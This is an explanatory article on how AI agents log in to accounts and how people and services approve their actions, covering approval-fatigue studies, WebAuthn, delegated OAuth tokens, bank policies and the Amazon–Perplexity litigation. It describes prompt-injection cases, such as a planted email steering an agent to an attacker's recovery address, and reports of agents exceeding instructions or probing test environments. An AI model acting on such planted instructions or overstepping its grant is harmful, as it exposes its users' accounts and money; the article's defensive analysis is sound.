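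A second factor protects new logins and sensitive changes if it is on a device that the agent can't reach. A security key that needs a touch is a good choice. A text message is as weak as an emailed code if the phone copies its messages to the computer. A person has to be available to use the second factor, so an agent that needs the key overnight has to wait until its owner wakes up. The owner also needs a spare key in case the first is lost. The second factor doesn't affect tokens and sessions that already exist, so those still have to be cleared out.

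Companies can also decide in advance what happens when an agent meets an obstacle. For its evaluations, Anthropic has built a classifier that detects aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. More simply, a company could pause the agent at every authentication error and show the error to its user. This would cause some pointless interruptions, because websites refuse requests for many harmless reasons. It would also miss cases like the property map, where the obstacle was a limit on clicking.

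The easiest improvement for the developer is to revoke the old administrator token. This takes a minute, unless a forgotten program still depends on it. When such tokens stay active for years, it is often because nobody is sure whether anything still uses them.

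## How good a check is the person who approves?

A security key that the agent can't touch brings a person back into the process, as does the fingerprint prompt that 1Password shows before it fills in a login. The protection this adds depends on whether a person really acted and whether she understood what she was approving. A site can get good evidence that someone acted, but the evidence on how well people understand what they approve is discouraging.

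### One dangerous command among many

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic compared its automated check with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

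Testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Security researchers call this decline approval fatigue.

People were also a poor backup for the software. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers blocked only six of them. Requiring both to approve every command would have stopped 943 dangerous ones, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode stopped alone.

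In ordinary use, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate isn't proof of carelessness. A stronger sign of carelessness is that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, but they may do so because they prefer a different design, so plan rejections and prompt approvals don't measure the same kind of vigilance.

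Anthropic was testing its own product, just before turning it on for most subscribers. The testers weren't risking their own projects or accounts, and may have assumed the test environment was harmless. Anthropic also didn't report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the study, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is too wide for these problems to easily explain, at least for shell commands.

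Shell commands are hard to judge, however. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information to make a real decision. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. A login request at least names a site that the user may recognize.

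### Would a login request get more attention?

Login requests are also rarer than shell commands, and they can appear in a different place, such as on a phone. Programmers say they look harder at requests that stand out. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain privileges more closely, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. 33.6% admitted to having become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, and the true share who have become less careful is probably higher.

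Anthropic's testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session, which suggests that novelty alone doesn't make people much better at catching them. But the dangerous prompt looked like all the others. The testers might have caught more if the request had appeared on another device and concerned a different kind of action.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested decisions closer to those of ordinary users. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading her private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of these seven. That is far better than 13.6%, and it suggests that people judge plain-language requests more carefully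 than commands. Even so, 12 of the 34 people in this group let the agent read private messages, and 12 let it read recent bank transactions.

Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. A participant may have wanted the $12 travel insurance once the agent suggested it. Yan's simulation also put no real money or messages at risk. But participants in another group, who could set rules in advance, approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. Participants in every group reported feeling highly in control, so a user's confidence is a poor guide to how well an approval prompt protects her.

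The closest evidence on login approvals doesn't involve agents. Many companies send a notification to an employee's phone when she signs in, and an attacker who has her password can try to log in moments after she does, hoping that she approves both requests. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, tested a defense in which the login page and the phone each show a code, and the user should approve only if the codes match. The 65 participants, who each completed 24 trials, approved over 95% of genuine logins but also about half of the fraudulent ones. Using six-character codes instead of four-character ones made no significant difference.

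An agent could create the same confusion without an attacker timing the request. If a user has just asked the agent to check her work calendar, she expects a login request and may approve one for her personal mail without noticing the difference. The test probably made people less careful than they would be at home, since few people log in 24 times in a row, but each participant had a code to compare and a reason to compare it.

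People respond to real prompts quickly. *DuoLungo* (2026) analyzed sign-ins by 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, during the 2024–2025 academic year, and found that they took about eight seconds on average to respond to a notification. Yan's participants who approved every action also took about eight seconds per decision (142 seconds for 18 actions). That is enough time to read a site's name, but hardly enough to work out why the agent is trying to go there.

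None of these studies tested an agent's request for a login. People would probably catch more bad login requests than bad shell commands, but they would probably still approve many that looked like what they expected.

### What a touch on a security key proves

Passkeys and security keys both follow *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard from the web standards body W3C. When a user registers a passkey, her authenticator (the device or program that holds it) creates a pair of cryptographic keys, keeps the private key, and gives the public key to the site.

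To log her in later, the site sends a challenge, which is a new random number. The browser combines this with the site's address into a short record called the client data. The authenticator waits for the user to touch it or give a fingerprint, then signs:

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data + hash of client data)

The hash is a short fingerprint of the client data, and it changes if anything in the data changes. The site checks the signature with the public key. A stolen signature is useless for a later login, because the next challenge will be different. A fake site also can't pass a signature on to the real site, because the signed data contains the fake site's address.

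The authenticator data includes two flags, which Ubisecure's *fido webauthn api* lists as "user present" and "user verified". User presence means that somebody, not necessarily the customer, performed a physical action such as touching the key. User verification means that the authenticator checked who it was, usually with a PIN, fingerprint or face. Corbado's *WebAuthn user verification and user presence* explains that the authenticator does this check itself and sends the site only the result. A site that wants evidence that its customer was there should require the "user verified" flag.

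W3C says a successful login proves the user's "presence and consent". If the authenticator works as it should, the signature it produces is good evidence of presence. But the signature covers a random number and a web address, not the recovery address or app being approved. If an agent triggers a request while the owner is expecting a different one from the same site, her touch on the authenticator produces an equally valid signature.

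Most security keys have no screen, so the computer has to show any prompt. An agent that controls the computer may influence what the owner sees before she touches the key. W3C also allows authenticators that are ordinary software on a general-purpose computer. If an agent can operate that software, or holds the key itself, the flags may be set with nobody there. A site can ask for attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of the authenticator's type, but it doesn't have to.

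A site can sometimes add a passkey without a touch from the user. According to PPC Land's *webauthn level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*, the latest version of the standard lets a site create one in the background after a password login, if the browser recognizes that the user has already consented. The browser then doesn't require user presence or verification. This helps people move away from passwords, and the new passkey should end up in the user's own authenticator. But an investigator can't assume that a person was at the keyboard when the site created it.

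Some services already ask for a passkey when someone makes a sensitive change. Google Ads has required one since July 15, 2026 to change who can access an account, and since August 5 to issue new refresh tokens through its developer interface. Like GitHub's sudo mode, this helps only if the agent can't complete the check itself.

### Tying an approval to one action

To get evidence of what the owner approved, the service has to include the change in what she signs. The service writes a short description from its own records, giving the account, the action, the target and an expiry time. It sends this to a device that the agent doesn't control, such as her phone, which displays it. If she approves, the phone signs exactly that description:

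approval = Sign(private key, hash of (account, action, target, expiry, one-time number))

Before making the change, the service recomputes the hash from the pending request. If the agent has altered even one letter of the target, the hashes differ and the approval fails. The one-time number stops the agent from using the same approval twice.

Vivek Vuppala's design in Biometric Update covers retries under single-use approvals. If the connection drops after the service accepts a request, the agent can't tell whether the request succeeded and will try again. The service should recognize the identical request and return the original result without acting again. A request for a different target needs a new confirmation.

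Several companies now sell parts of a human approval system for AI agents. Hypr's AgentPass, a product for businesses, routes an agent's connections through a gateway that keeps the credentials for company tools and issues short-lived tokens for one tool at a time. Hypr says the agent starts with no permissions and can use only tools that its human supervisor's role allows (Biometric Update, *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows*). AgentPass prompts the supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey.

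That puts the decision with a named person and keeps the credential away from the agent. It is unclear from Biometric Update's account whether the passkey signs the details of the operation or only confirms who the supervisor is, which determines what the record can prove later. Coverage also depends on the operating system, since Hypr can route and block coding agents' traffic on Macs but mainly reports what they do on Windows 11.

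Proof, an identity company, takes a different approach with *x401*, a draft protocol in which the service receiving a request requires the evidence. When an agent requests a protected page, the service replies with its own description of the proof it needs, preferably signed. The agent can pass this description to the person's digital wallet but may not alter it. Once the person approves, the wallet returns the proof and the agent repeats its request with the proof attached.

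Proof advertises that x401 binds a person's identity "to each action, not just to session". The draft allows this but doesn't ensure it. It attaches the proof requirement to a route (a URL on the service), and one route might handle changes to any recovery address, so the service would have to include the particular address in what the person approves. After the first proof, the service can also issue a short-lived token that the agent can reuse for later requests without a new proof. Until the token expires, it creates the same kind of gap as GitHub's two-hour window. Tying the proof to a particular agent is optional.

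Proof's *Introducing x401* also describes a signed mandate, in which a person sets out what her agent may do, how much it may spend, which services it may use and for how long. A mandate suits shopping, where she may not care which of ten sellers the agent picks. It is a bad way to authorize a new recovery address, because all that matters there is the exact address.

The check also depends on who displays the request. Biometric Update reports that in Proof's integration with ChatGPT, the agent presents the requested action to the user, who then approves it biometrically. A misled agent might describe the action inaccurately, so the wallet should show the service's own wording before signing.

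Other companies focus on proving that a person is present. Yubico's *Beyond the login* announces a preview feature that lets developers request a signature from a security key for a particular action, such as altering a company's database. The key still can't show its owner what she is signing. iProov checks for a live human face when someone approves an action, according to Biometric Update's *iProov brings liveness proof to AI agent authorization with HAPS implementation*. Its chief executive argues that agents "will never have faces". That is a fair point about presence, but the person approving the action may not have read the request.

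### Two requests for the same change

Suppose a woman leaving her job asks her agent to replace her work address with her personal one, j.moreno@example.com, on every account that uses the work address for recovery. A planted email misleads the agent into entering j.moreno@example.net, which belongs to an attacker. At 10:00 her mail service prompts her to approve the change.

| | Bad request | Good request |
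|---|---|---|
| Where she sees it | On the computer the agent is using | In the mail service's app on her phone |
| Who writes it | The agent | The mail service, from the pending change |
| Wording | "Please approve so I can finish updating your account." | "Change the recovery address for your mail account from j.moreno@work.example to j.moreno@example.net? Anyone who reads mail at the new address may be able to reset your password." |
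| What her approval covers | Any protected change for two hours | This change, once, before 10:05 |
| What the service keeps | A record that she touched her key | The wording she saw, with her signature |

She will probably approve the bad request, because she did ask the agent to update her account. Her touch is genuine and the log will be accurate, but the attacker can now reset her password. The agent can also make other protected changes until noon.

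The good request gives her a chance to spot the wrong address, but Jubur's participants missed about half of the mismatched codes, so she may well overlook ".net". The service could instead ask her to type the new address on her phone, without showing her the agent's version, and reject the change if the two differ. She would type the address she knows, and the attack would fail even if she noticed nothing. Jubur and colleagues describe a milder version for logins, in which the user selects the matching code instead of pressing "approve". Typing an address takes longer, but people rarely need to change it.

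### Should software decide instead?

If an automated check catches far more dangerous commands than people do, a company might reasonably ask why it should involve people at all. Anthropic's evidence strongly supports using software to check routine shell commands. Among real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, the company found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so other differences between the sessions may explain part of that gap.

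Deleting a production database looks dangerous whoever asks for it, but whether a new recovery address is harmless or disastrous depends on whether it belongs to the account's owner or a thief. The request can look identical in both cases, and the owner's instructions to the agent may not settle the question, because she may never have mentioned the address. She knows whether the address is hers and whether she wants the change, while a classifier can only estimate this.

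People also provide accountability. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, argues that logs and policy checks assume a named person's authorization but produce no evidence of it. In TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, a product manager at Yubico similarly says the hard problem is proving that a specific human approved an action. Yubico sells the keys that would provide this proof, and has joined IBM and the login company Auth0 in a design that sends the details of a high-risk action to a named decision maker through a separate channel.

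Holding the person who approves accountable can be unfair to her. If a company shows an employee a vague prompt, along with hundreds of others that day, and then points to her signature when something goes wrong, it has shifted the blame without gaining much protection. A record of what she saw makes it harder to blame her unfairly, because it would also show how vague the prompt was.

People may still approve unauthorized actions when software chooses which requests they see. In one of Yan's groups, a model flagged all seven unauthorized actions for human review, and participants approved 46% of them. The prompts described each action neutrally, without warning that it went beyond the task, so a clearer warning might have helped. A company can also have the software refuse some requests itself. Auto mode, for example, is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside destination,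 so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Requiring a person to change her recovery address herself may be better than asking her to approve the change. She can approve it just by not objecting, but to make it she has to open the settings page and enter an address, so she has to know what she wants. Some of the programmers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed already work this way. One would probably change system settings personally, and another prefers to handle deletions. The studies of approval prompts are therefore stronger evidence against products that replace a person's own login with a button than against a rule that she changes her recovery address herself. She can still be tricked into making the wrong change, but she can't make it by reflex in the middle of other work.

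## Should agents use people's logins at all?

When a customer approves an agent's login to her bank account, she and the agent's maker have agreed to it, but her bank may not have. The account holder, the agent's maker and the service that runs the account all have some claim to decide what an agent may do there. In the autumn of 2026, several large US companies told agents to stay out of their customers' accounts. Giving agents limited access in their own names instead would meet some of these companies' objections, but not all.

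### Agents in customers' bank accounts

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in September 2026. Some bank customers gave Muse or similar agents their usernames and passwords so the agents could manage their money. On October 13, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told investors that the bank would not let in just any outside agent, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*. Dimon called doing so "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan".

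On October 22 the news site Axios reported that major banks were detecting outside agents in customers' accounts. Madison Mills, an Axios reporter, told CBS that in many cases customers had shared their logins, against the bank's terms of service. In other cases Axios had found evidence of what looked like agents acting without the customer's approval. For example, one agent called a bank to complain without consulting the account holder.

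The second claim is more alarming but has weaker support. Two unnamed people confirmed to Reuters that banks were blocking agents, but only Axios reported that agents had exceeded their instructions, as International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* points out. Axios didn't say how many accounts were affected and identified no confirmed losses.

The banks' own statements are stronger evidence, though they mostly describe policies rather than incidents. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* collects several of them.

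| Institution | What it has said publicly | What the press reported without its confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Third parties may not obtain customers' credentials and log in for them; read-only data is available through open banking providers | It is dealing with agents in customers' accounts |
| Citi | Outside agents may not log in to accounts or transact on its platforms; some providers get read-only access | |
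| Charles Schwab | It blocks unauthorized agents, including Muse, and is developing connections that can't move money | |
| Morgan Stanley | It has not observed unauthorized agents on its platforms | It has begun blocking outside agents |
| Wells Fargo | Customers may use agents at their own risk, under terms effective November 24 | It is dealing with agents in customers' accounts |

Open banking providers are companies that fetch account data through a connection the bank has approved, as budgeting apps often do.

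Schwab gave the only figure. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said it blocked attempts by major agents in the "tens and twenties" each week, which is very few for a brokerage of its size. Wurster thinks the number is low because few people use agents this way for their finances. He said Schwab blocked the agents because it wanted "control over authentication and the experience", according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report*.

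A banking industry source told Reuters that banks typically spot and block transactions by agents using customers' credentials. Since the password is correct, banks presumably rely on other signs, such as a connection from a data center or unusually regular clicking. An agent running in the customer's own browser would be harder to spot than one running in the cloud.

### Whose permission counts?

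David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that a customer who shares her login with Muse may be breaking bank terms "requiring humans to log in themselves", but that such cases are "in no way cyberattacks". Gulf News reported a similar view from Reuters's industry source, who said access isn't automatically unauthorized if the account holder chose to share her details.

The dispute is partly about the word "unauthorized", because the customer has given the agent permission but the bank has not. Bank staff need to know whose permission is missing. If a thief is using a stolen password, they need to lock the account and call the customer, but if the customer invited the agent, they may only need to block it.

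Sacks proposed that banks that want limits could give agents read-only access, so that an agent could tell a customer she was spending too much on restaurants but couldn't pay for anything. Sacks called full access with the customer's credentials "a different risk category". The read-only proposal is close to what Chase and Citi already allow, so the two sides disagree less than the exchange suggests. They still disagree about whether a customer may let an agent of her choice move money, and whether it may use her password to do so.

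The banks' rules also differ in whether they cover what an agent does after the customer logs in. The rule that Chase's spokeswoman described is about third parties obtaining credentials. A customer who signed in herself and then handed the browser to an agent might comply with it, although Dimon's statement suggests that Chase would still object. Citi's policy also bars agents from transacting on its platforms, so a customer who logs in through a takeover or a password-manager prompt can satisfy a rule about logins and still breach the policy when the agent transacts.

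Wells Fargo instead puts the risk on the customer. Its new terms treat every transaction an agent starts as authorized by the customer, and disclaim any duty to monitor agents. Chase's updated agreement, effective January 1, 2027, has a similar clause. If a planted message tricked an agent into paying a stranger, the bank could argue that the customer had authorized the payment. Whether that argument would succeed depends on the circumstances and the law, but a customer who shares her password risks being refused a refund.

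Banks' security concerns are real, but banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, so they aren't neutral judges of how much access their customers' agents should have. Checking accounts pay about 0.1% on average, and Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, has warned that agents could automatically move customers' spare cash to alternatives paying 3.3% to 5%. On $10,000, a customer would earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. By one estimate, this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Read-only access protects banks from this loss as well as from fraud, because an agent can recommend a better account but can't move the money there.

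### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity are having the same argument in court. The assistant in Comet, Perplexity's browser, can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to stop for the time being, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026).

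Precedent seemed to favor Amazon. In a 2016 case between Facebook and Power Ventures, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a platform could revoke an outside company's access even though users had willingly shared their credentials. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that no court had applied this approach to AI agents before the Amazon case.

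On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order against Perplexity. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Comet runs on the user's computer and that its assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, with Perplexity's help. It called the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

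That is a narrow win for account holders. The court limited its ruling to computer access on the facts before it, and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. So a user's permission may protect an agent's maker from a hacking claim without giving the user a right to use the agent on the site. Eric Goldman, a law professor whose blog published McCarthy's analysis, asks whether Amazon could now pursue the users.

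The reasoning may also not apply well to cloud agents. ChatGPT's cloud browser contacts websites from a remote machine that OpenAI provides, so a court could decide that OpenAI is accessing them. Goldman expects courts to look closely at what each agent's maker does and reach inconsistent results.

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Later that month, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Eslinger reported on December 1, in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026), that the trial judge had since cut some of Amazon's claims but was letting those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed. No court has yet decided the case as a whole.

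Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse agent on September 20, without waiting for a court ruling, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Users who sent Muse shopping on Amazon saw a notice that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Muse doesn't identify itself, appears to capture and store customers' credentials, and bypasses the personalized parts of the store. Meta says Muse can't see passwords, which go into secure storage. Both companies could be right about the passwords, because a company can store a password without showing it to its model.

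If Muse had its own identity and never held a customer's password, that would answer Amazon's first two complaints but not the third. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity says Amazon's real objection is that agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

### Access in the agent's own name

Under delegated access, a service issues limited access to an agent in the agent's own name, on a person's behalf, and she keeps her login to herself. Suppose a bank offered this for payments, and a customer wanted an agent to pay an electricity bill of $84.20. The process could work like this:

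1. The agent's maker registers it with the bank, and the agent receives a cryptographic key of its own.
2. The customer signs in to the bank in her own browser. The bank shows her which agent is asking, and she approves one payment of up to $90 to City Electric from her checking account.
3. The agent proves its identity with its key and requests a token for the payment.
4. The bank compares the request with her approval and issues a token that works for five minutes.
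5. The agent submits the payment. The bank checks it against the token and records both the customer and the agent.

If she changes her mind, she cancels the agent's access and keeps her password. The log also separates her actions from the agent's.

Ordinary OAuth, the method behind the photo-printing example, already handles much of this. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes two extensions that fill gaps. OAuth token exchange lets a program trade one token for another that identifies both a subject (the person on whose behalf it acts) and an actor (the program doing the work). Rich authorization requests replace a broad label such as "payments" with a structured description of what the program may do. In step 3, the agent's request might contain these fields:

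| Field | Value in this example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `grant_type` | Token exchange | Asks the bank to trade existing tokens for a new one |
| `subject_token` | A token from the customer's approval | Identifies the customer |
| `actor_token` | A token issued to the agent | Identifies the agent |
| `authorization_details` | Type: bill payment. Payee: City Electric. Amount: $84.20. From: checking | Describes the one action requested |

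The new token contains the customer's name, the agent's name, the payment details and the expiry time. If a planted email persuades the agent to pay someone else, the bank refuses the payment because the payee doesn't match the one in the token. The agent can't use the token to change the customer's recovery address either.

The standards supply only the format, so the bank still has to decide what a "bill payment" may include and check every field. A token that names the agent doesn't prove that the agent is the one using it if a thief can copy it and use it elsewhere, so another extension, DPoP, ties the token to a key that the agent holds. If the planted email reaches the agent before step 2, the agent may still propose the wrong payee, and the customer may approve it.

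### Roles that agents can't take on

A company can go further and make some permissions unavailable to agents, even if someone approves their use in the moment. AWS recommends this on its cloud platform, where people and programs temporarily take on "roles", each with a set of permissions. The company labels its agents as agents and the roles meant for staff as human roles. An organization-wide rule stops anything labeled as an agent from taking on a human role.

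Suppose an agent repairing a sales report finds that it could fix the problem with an administrator's role. It can ask for the role, but the platform will deny the request. AWS wants companies to restrict the human roles as well, because if only the agent is restricted, it may still be able to take on a permitted role and use it to reach another.

When an agent works on a customer's behalf, AWS's software checks the customer's token and issues a separate one that identifies both the customer and the agent. The agent never acts under the customer's login. AWS can also keep tokens for outside services in a vault, sorted by agent and user, so that an agent can't fetch one user's token while working for another. While a stored token remains valid, the agent can use it without asking the user to sign in again, which is convenient for long tasks but also gives the agent standing access to the service.

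Unlike much else in this field, these are working products, though AWS's guidance includes no measurements of how well the separation works. The design has two weaknesses. The rule depends on labels, so it can miss an agent that nobody labeled. If an engineer runs a coding agent on a laptop that holds her own AWS login, the platform will also treat the agent as her.

AWS warns that its labels don't appear in every kind of log entry. It recommends putting "agent" in each agent's role name so that investigators can search for that instead.

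### A passkey for agents

The Agent Authenticator, which Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan proposed in November 2026, would give agents something like the passkeys people use, but without requiring a person's touch at every login.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program on the computer holds the agent's keys in secure hardware, one for each service. The model never receives a key. When the agent contacts a service, the software that runs the agent takes the address from the live connection, so an attacker can't pass off their site as the real one by misleading the model.

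A person sets the limits in a mandate, which states which services and actions the agent may use, which actions need fresh approval, and when the mandate expires. She signs it with her ordinary passkey. The passkey signs a hash of the mandate instead of the usual random number, so her signature covers that exact mandate, and existing security keys don't have to change.

With this system, the developer whose publishing token expired overnight could have signed a mandate in the morning that let the agent publish one package until Friday, with her approval for each release. When the agent finished its fix, the authenticator would have sent a description of the release to her phone. Her approval would have covered only that release. The registry would have checked her approval, the mandate and the agent's key before issuing a short-lived token. If she had been asleep, the release would have waited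 for her approval.

The old administrator token on her machine would have kept working until she revoked it, so a new system protects her only after she removes the old credentials it was meant to replace.

Ganesan compared the design with five real incidents and judged that it would have blocked three and contained two. For example, a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud stole developers' tokens and used them to publish infected packages. Under the proposal, the keys couldn't have left the developers' machines, and each release would have needed a person's approval. These are reasoned judgments about a design that nobody has fully built. Ganesan reports no tests of its speed, security or ease of use, and has not yet formally verified the protocol.

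This approach may be weakest on ordinary computers. Secure hardware stops a thief from copying a key, but most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature. The authenticator has to use software to tell the agent's requests from those of malicious code on the same machine, and anyone with administrator rights can defeat that check. Ganesan accepts that people may approve these prompts without reading them, and the results with Claude Code's testers suggest that many would.

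### Where delegated access falls short

The biggest practical obstacle to giving agents narrow, short-lived tokens is that many services issue only broad, permanent ones. Agents often connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, the programs that provide those connections. It found that 88% required credentials but only 8.5% used OAuth, and more than half relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens.

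US banks face little legal pressure to offer agents an alternative to customers' logins. A 2024 federal rule would have required banks to share customers' data with authorized outside companies for free, through dedicated connections. Banks' trade groups sued, a court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, April 1, 2026, passed without effect. The consumer finance regulator sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. National Law Review lists fees and who may represent a customer among the unsettled issues. The original rule covered data rather than payments, so it would have helped an agent read an account but not pay a bill.

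Without such access, a customer who wants an agent's help has to share her login or give up the help, which weakens the services' case. A bank can fairly refuse agents that log in with passwords if it offers them a safe connection instead. But a company that offers no such connection is also deciding which software its customers may use, and it may have a rival product to sell. Schwab, for instance, has launched its own AI assistant while blocking Muse.

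A broad grant can also recreate the danger of a shared password. In 2025 a malicious post in a public code project led an agent to read its user's private projects and publish their contents. The agent had a token, not a password, but the token covered every project the user could reach. MCP doesn't prevent this by itself. Schwab's planned connections will be read-only because Schwab intends to refuse transactions, but another company could use the same protocol to let an agent do anything.

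Another way to limit the damage is to give the agent an account with little in it. Robinhood, a stock-trading company, offers agent accounts with limits, a kill switch and separate funds, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer bears the risk, but she can decide in advance how much money to expose. This works better for money than for email, because she can't easily put a small, harmless part of her correspondence in a separate mailbox.

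Delegated access also begins with a login, because someone has to sign in and approve the first grant. A misled agent in a signed-in browser could approve its own access, much as Hossen's agents approved an outsider's app. It would then have a token in its own name that was properly issued and accurately logged, but that the user never meant it to have. So only a person should make the first grant, as with changes to passkeys and recovery addresses, and they should do it in a browser the agent can't control. After that, the agent doesn't need the person's login for the work the grant covers.

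Better standards won't settle who decides whether an agent gets access. The IETF, NIST and the FIDO Alliance, a payment and login industry group, are all working on agent identity, and Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would tell a company when a personal agent is acting for a customer. If an agent identifies itself honestly, a bank can more easily apply sensible limits, but the agent is also easier to block. Meta therefore has a reason to want some assurance of access before Muse identifies itself. Amazon has been blocking Muse partly because it doesn't identify itself.
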